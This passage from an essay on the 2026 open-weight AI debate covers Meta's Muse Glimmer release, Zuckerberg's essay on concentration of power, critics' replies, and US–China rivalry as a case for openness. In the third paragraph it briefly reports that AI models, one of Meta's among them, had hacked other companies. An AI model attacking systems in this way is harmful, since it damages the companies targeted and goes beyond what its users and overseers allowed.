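The caution lasted about a year. On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay. ICT Business describes Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a single consumer graphics card and has a licence with few restrictions. TechCentral.ie says Meta developed it partly from the closed Muse Spark. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, and to let an independent board approve its safety criteria and review whether releases met them. The board's role is similar to the consent rule Altman proposed for OpenAI in November 2015, except that Altman would have sat on the board himself.

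In the essay, Zuckerberg called concentrated control the main risk of AI and warned that if other laboratories lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals" (quoted in Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Two years earlier he had counted on larger institutions to keep bad actors in check. Both concerns can be valid, but he now treats those institutions' advantage in computing power as a threat, when in the first essay he treated it as a safeguard. Giving individuals a model they can run on their laptops doesn't remove that advantage.

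Critics objected to the essay for different reasons. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anybody could control something far more capable. Alexander had made the same objection in 2015, and Aguirre now had incidents to support it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that people need open AI to protect themselves from AI-assisted hacking. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, and he hoped for as much competition as possible.

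Ben Goertzel, whose 2012 paper had argued for a society of evenly matched AIs, made the related point that power can be balanced among a system's users while control of the system is not (summarised in Shimabukuro 2026). If everyone's personal AI runs on Meta's computers, people may be equal to one another but all depend on Meta. The criticism applies less to Glimmer, which users can run at home, than to the much stronger services that Meta hosts.

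### Rivalry with China as a reason for openness

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values", partly because open models might become global standards, though it also gave commercial and scientific reasons. Chinese developers reached that position first. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories "the global default for open-weight AI" and proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights in the United States. Hedlin made a similar case in September 2026, listing models from four Chinese developers among the most capable open ones and arguing that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't cede the field. Safer American models would protect ordinary users from accidents but would do little against attackers, who can choose whichever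 model has the weakest safeguards.

Zuckerberg used the same reasoning for Meta. He presented the company's commercial interests as national ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on the other side of the debate. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions for benefiting "foreign labs". He particularly objected to a crackdown on distillation. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models.

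By then few people in the industry openly wanted a general ban. Microsoft hosted a letter of 24 July that urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. The letter argued that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. Four days later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both companies opposed such bans. Anthropic still wanted limits on dangerous models. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and in late September Anthropic published a report arguing that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

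*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the dispute that October as one between Anthropic's Amodei and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who wanted the US to develop more open models. Each man's position suits his business, since Anthropic competes with free models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them. Lawyers and security analysts had meanwhile begun to ask what restrictions would involve. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers how losing open models would affect countries that want control over their own AI.

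National rivalry has therefore become the main reason for openness in arguments addressed to the US government, but elsewhere people still make arguments similar to Musk and Altman's in 2015. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power. She had led the 2023 paper against releasing the most dangerous models, but her positions are consistent, because a stronger reason against openness can outweigh a good reason for it. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open models as a way for activists to fight authoritarian governments, and accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop them.

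The two reasons lead to different conclusions about foreign models. A good open model from China gives everyone one more alternative, so someone who wants to prevent any company from controlling AI should welcome it, while someone who wants the United States to win should regard it as a defeat. By the first standard, Chinese laboratories, whatever their motives, have done more than OpenAI in recent years for the goal that OpenAI announced in 2015, because they have made it much harder for a few American companies to be the only suppliers of capable AI.

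Rivalry is also a less dependable reason to publish. A country that gives models away to win users may stop once it has won them, or once a model is valuable enough to keep for its military. *Beyond the Binary* anticipated that the US might encourage open models up to a certain level but protect the most advanced ones as national security assets, and that the Chinese government might restrict its own companies in the same way. Bostrom had raised the same problem about a single laboratory's openness, which the laboratory could later reverse.
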